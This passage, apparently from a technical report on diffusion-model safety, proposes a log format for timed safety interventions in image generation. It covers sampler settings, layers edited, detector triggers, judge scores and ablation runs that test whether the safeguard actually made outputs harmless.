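Nobody appears to have proposed a standard log for timed interventions. *Decoupled Safety Control* comes closest by reporting how often its method used its own correction instead of the default at each step, but these figures are totals over many prompts. The entries below are inferred from the tests and failures described above.

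| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, including adapters and text encoder | The same layer or step can have a different role in another model |
| Sampler, number of steps and guidance weight | They affect both the image and the noise level at each step |
| Prompt and seed | They allow an exact repeat |
| Noise levels at which the intervention acted | Step numbers don't carry over to other samplers |
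| Layers changed | An edit may miss copies of the same information elsewhere |
| Strength, and the resulting change to the partial image | Equal settings can have very unequal effects |
| Trigger: detector version, score and threshold | It shows why the intervention started, or why it didn't |
| Outcome: final image, judge version and score | Later reviewers can apply a different judge |

Such a log can be small. If the software reproduces runs exactly, the log doesn't need to store the partial images, because a reviewer can regenerate them from the seed and settings. It should include runs in which the detector raised no alarm, since a reviewer can't find missed cases in a log of alarms alone. For a random sample of runs, the operator should also repeat the generation with the intervention off and record both outcomes. Without those repeats, a reviewer can see that the safeguard acted and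 that the image was harmless, but can't tell whether the safeguard made it harmless.
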